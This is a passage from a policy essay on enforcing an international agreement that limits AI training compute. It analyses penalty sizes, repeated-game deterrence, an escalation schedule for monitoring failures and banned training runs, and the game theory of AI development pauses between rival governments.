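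The model assumes that the gain accumulates evenly and stops when the response begins. Neither is likely for a training run, because most of its value may come at the end and a halt to chip deliveries wouldn't interrupt it. The model also assumes that the violator serves the whole penalty and cares only about averages. If the violator expects its rival to lift a 60-day suspension after 20 days, the penalty has to be three times as harsh per day to have the same effect.

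This calculation is least useful when the gain is decisive. Suppose the finished AI model is worth another 1,000 units and the training run ends before either response. The penalty then has to exceed 1,500 units with a 30-day response and 1,461 with a three-day one, so responding faster barely reduces the penalty needed. The parties may be unable to impose a loss that large, particularly if the new model helps its owner resist the penalty. A penalty also can't undo the gain once somebody has hidden copies of the model, so the parties would have to stop the run before it finishes.

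### What repetition and automation add

The parties will also deal with each other after a violation, which gives them a further reason to comply. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, a 2026 paper on contracts between AI agents, analyses a repeated game in which everyone sees every breach and a breach ends cooperation for good. If the players value the future enough, complying is in their interest. For example, suppose compliance is worth 3 units a round, cheating yields 5 once, and each later round without cooperation is worth 1. A player complies if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

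Inspectors won't see every breach. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who see each other's individual moves but not the strategy behind them. The players cooperate until a statistical test indicates that someone has deviated, and the test has to keep the chance of punishing an innocent player low. This approach suits recurring breaches, such as monitoring failures. It is less useful for a seven-hour training run, which may be over before enough evidence builds up.

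In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of a cartel, firms see the market price but not one another's output, and they start a temporary price war whenever the price falls too low. Nobody in the model cheats, but price wars still happen because demand sometimes falls by chance. The firms have to go through with these price wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. Parties to a compute agreement would also have to accept some undeserved penalties, which is a good reason to keep penalties short. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly finding a violation, and any such finding ended the agreement, the agreement would have only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If each wrong finding led to a 60-day suspension instead, the average loss would be three days a year.

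All of this depends on there being another round. A government that expects one training run to settle the competition has little reason to care about later rounds.

An automatic penalty is meant to convince the other side that it will be carried out. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such commitments to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea with surveys in Britain about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version President Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other a computer launches automatically.

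In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. Among 117 members of Parliament, automation made no significant difference to either estimate, but it made them about 9 points less willing to cross Russia's line. Making a vague threat explicit had more consistent effects, increasing its credibility and people's willingness to back down in both groups.

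An invader's nuclear threat is only loosely analogous to a penalty that both sides have accepted, and the respondents had nothing at stake. The results still suggest that negotiators should work first on stating the penalty exactly. Automating it may add less, at least when the audience is politicians.

### The schedule

| Step | Trigger | Evidence needed | Time limit | Consequence | Who can stop it | How it ends |
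|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Late filing, wrong figures or a monitoring alert | The missed date, the figures or the alert | Reply within 10 days for paperwork, 12 hours for an alert | A question and an offer of help | Nobody | The answer checks out |
| Extra inspection | No adequate reply, or 10²³ FLOP of unmonitored capacity at a site within 30 days | Dates and equipment logs | Access within 24 hours | Inspection, with an unmonitored cluster idle meanwhile | Panel majority, within 12 hours, if the inspection is abusive | Inspectors restore monitoring and resolve the discrepancy |
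| Suspended approvals | Inspectors kept out, a cluster not idled, or 10²⁴ FLOP unaccounted for | The inspectorate's certificate | At once | No new runs above 10²² FLOP | Panel majority | On the day inspectors certify that the problem is solved |
| Suspended chip deliveries or licences | Evidence of a banned run or an undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 days of suspended approvals | Two independent kinds to start, clear and convincing evidence to continue; for the 14 days, the certificate | Accuser may start at once; panel rules within 30 days | 60 days without deliveries or renewals, repeated if the violation continues | The accuser before the ruling, or a panel majority | In stages, as inspectors count chips and account for runs |
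| Release of the other party | A confirmed banned run, with the model not surrendered | The panel's finding | 30 days after the finding | The injured party may train up to the size of the banned run | The violator by surrendering the model, or the injured party by declining | After 90 days, or when the violator surrenders the model |

A case doesn't have to pass through every step. Evidence of a banned run, for example, leads directly to suspended deliveries.

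No step needs a joint decision, so neither government can veto one. The questions, inspections and suspended approvals follow automatically unless the panel intervenes. The agreement authorises in advance the suspension of deliveries until the panel rules. If the panel confirms the violation, the suspension continues automatically. The accuser then no longer has to defend it every week against its own exporters, but also can't trade it away, because it ends only under the agreed conditions for relief.

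The limit on unmonitored capacity is in FLOP because a fixed number of hours would be too strict for small clusters or too generous for large ones. The inspectorate assumes that unmonitored chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents then uses up 10²³ FLOP in nearly three days, one of 10,000 in seven hours and one of 100,000 in 42 minutes. Short failures count towards the same total, so an operator can't avoid the rule by switching the monitor off for half an hour every day.

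Under an approval rule like the one in the MIRI draft, the accuser's inspectors could suspend approvals simply by not signing. Under this schedule, they would need the inspectorate's certificate or a technical objection to the run itself to do so, so that neither government could hold up lawful research over a tariff dispute.

To penalise the United States, the parties would have to agree to withhold a named supply other than chips, perhaps rare earths, or use licences that both governments must sign.

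### A chip register 20 days late

A government fails to submit its register of 5,000 newly delivered H100-equivalents. The inspectorate writes on the first day and offers help with the software. The government doesn't reply within ten days, so inspectors visit the warehouse on day 11 and find the chips in sealed crates. On day 20 the register arrives, the numbers match, and the inspectorate closes the case.

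The government faces a small penalty: the exporter holds back the next monthly lot until the day the government files the register. The exporter can do this without a finding of guilt. A 60-day suspension would be excessive, and the other side might hesitate to use it.

This delay is harmless because the chips were still in sealed crates. If all 5,000 chips had been running from the first day, they could have passed 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and reached 3.4 × 10²⁴ by day 20. A ten-day deadline for paperwork is therefore safe only if the agreement forbids switching on chips before they are registered. If the inspectors had found the chips running, the chips would have counted as an undeclared cluster and the case would have moved straight to suspended deliveries.

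### A monitoring failure of unclear cause

At two in the morning, the monitors on a declared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents stop reporting. The operator blames a power surge. By nine the cluster could have performed 10²³ FLOP, so the operator must keep the chips idle until the monitors work again. Inspectors arrive within a day, find a burnt-out power supply and replace it. The cluster restarts 48 hours after the failure.

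Nobody has to decide whether the operator is lying. The possible unseen work is a tenth of the limit, and an honest operator loses 41 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the lost time is worth $820,000. The parties could make the rule easier to accept by compensating operators from a shared fund when the monitoring equipment is at fault.

Now suppose the operator keeps the chips running for three days. They could have performed slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so a banned run is possible but unproven. The inspectorate suspends approvals because the operator didn't idle the cluster, and it doesn't have to show what the chips computed. The government can get the approvals back by idling the cluster, letting inspectors repair the monitors and showing that most of the capacity went to lawful work. If it refuses for 14 days, the other side may suspend deliveries.

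This rule gives a rival a reason to sabotage the monitors. Each failure would idle a large cluster for a day or two, and the victim might struggle to prove who caused it. Backup monitors from different suppliers would help, as would letting the operator restart with resident inspectors watching while technicians repair the monitors.

Repeated failures deserve more suspicion, and the approach in *Test-then-Punish* fits them well. If an honest site has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure each month, about one such site in 450 will have four or more in a year by chance. With only a few dozen large sites, four failures at one of them would justify a much closer inspection. They wouldn't prove cheating, because one bad batch of sensors could cause all four.

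### A confirmed banned run by a party with a veto

One of the two powers secretly trains a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents for ten days, using 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 34 times the limit. On day 20 an engineer defects with internal records, and power readings from the site match them. The MIRI draft would require parties to offer whistleblowers asylum, which might encourage such a defection. The panel later confirms the violation. The consequences for the violator depend on how the agreement treats the penalty.

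| Version | When deliveries stop | Likely counter-move by the accused | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | Never, if the accused votes no | Veto the penalty and propose talks | No penalty under the agreement |
| Automatic on the panel's finding | Day 50 | Obstruct the panel | Slow, with little room for a deal |
| Pre-authorised | Day 23, if the accuser acts | Threaten the accuser or offer it something | The accuser may hold back |

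Under the discretionary version, the accused votes against its own punishment. The accuser can still protest, impose tariffs or rely on the general law of countermeasures. Finke expects great powers without shared control over each other's chips to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. That concern may restrain a government for years, but one that has decided to cheat has presumably already accepted the damage.

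When the penalty is automatic, the dispute shifts to whether it has been triggered. The accused government may refuse to appoint its panel member, keep inspectors out or claim that a private company acted without permission. The outside official can fill the empty seat, and the agreement can hold each government responsible for training runs on its territory. The accused may also have stockpiled chips before the run, since it knew which penalty would follow. The suspension starts on day 50 without another vote, but it still depends on customs officers to enforce it, and a president who opposes it can order them not to.

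Under the pre-authorised version, the accuser can stop the next shipment on day 23, before the panel rules. The accused will probably try to change the accuser's mind, perhaps by threatening to cut off rare earths, offering a trade concession or filing its own complaint. To keep complaints from becoming routine retaliation, the agreement should require the same two kinds of evidence for every complaint and end any suspension that starts without that evidence.

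The automatic version takes 30 days and, under the penalty model, needs a penalty of 71 units. The pre-authorised version takes three days, but its penalty follows only if the accuser acts. If the chance of that is 60 per cent, the overall chance of a penalty is 42 per cent and the required penalty is 55 units (23 ÷ 0.42). The pre-authorised version needs the smaller penalty as long as the chance that the accuser acts is above about 46 per cent. Even that is not assured, since the three European governments waited six years to use the Iran snapback.

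The schedule combines the two. The accuser may act early, and if it doesn't, the panel's finding starts the suspension on day 50. Buying off the accuser could therefore delay the suspension by 27 days but not prevent it. Either start comes too late to prevent the run, which passed the limit after seven hours. Suspending licences might stop the violator from using the model widely, if the licences work and the violator has no unlicensed chips. Halting deliveries would only slow the violator's next project.

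### Why releasing the other party is the last step

After a confirmed violation, the injured government will ask why it should still observe the limit. If it has a cluster of the same size, it could match the violator's 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days. But that would be a second banned run, and other countries might follow.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two powers in which the only penalty for cheating is that the other side restarts. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each government receives 2.5 units if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. If only one secretly advances and succeeds, it receives 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other side detects the advance in time and restarts, the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection and restart makes cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is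 about 2.5. At that rate, a government that cheats would still succeed about two times in three.

Carrying out the threat improves the injured government's result from 0.6 to 1.0, but both governments end up where they would have been without an agreement. Racing is also stable in this model, because neither government gains by stopping alone if it expects the other to race. The two governments could negotiate again, which Gan doesn't model, but they would trust each other less and have larger AI projects to stop.

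The threat also becomes less credible as the race becomes more dangerous. Gan assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both governments race. With the other values unchanged, restarting stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 53 per cent, because the injured government would rather fall behind than join in. In another version of the model, where an immediate race carries an 80 per cent risk, the threat becomes credible only after six months of the pause, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. So governments that want the limit because they fear a catastrophe may be unable to deter cheating by threatening to abandon it.

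The arrangement also weakens over time. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated at the beginning, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The leader therefore needs more monitoring to detect the follower's advance in time, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

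| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Equal powers, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |

The dates depend on the invented values, and the model leaves out false findings, so negotiators shouldn't plan around any particular month. The model seems more reliable in showing that a deadline short enough at the start becomes too long if chips keep accumulating. If the largest cluster doubled every six months, it would be 16 times bigger after two years, and the seven hours in the earlier calculation would shrink to 26 minutes. The parties should review the time limits every few months or cap the number of chips as well.

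The schedule is meant to contain the damage from releasing the injured party from the training limit. The violator has 30 days after the finding to surrender the model, which the two sides would keep under joint seal. If it refuses, the injured party may train up to the size of the confirmed run for 90 days, while both sides keep admitting inspectors. The schedule is still risky because nobody can prove that the violator kept no copy, and any model the injured party trains will still exist after the 90 days. A government that regrets the limit could also break it in the hope that its rival would use the release and so weaken the agreement.

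The parties could restore some of the balance by restricting the violator's computing instead of allowing its rival more. For example, the violator could leave 100,000 chips idle under inspection for ten days, which would give up as much computing as the banned run used. The parties could add a penalty by extending the shutdown. This would avoid creating another dangerous model, but the violator would keep whatever it had learned from the first. An injured government might accept this after a run slightly above the limit, but it would probably insist on the right to match a run 34 times as large.
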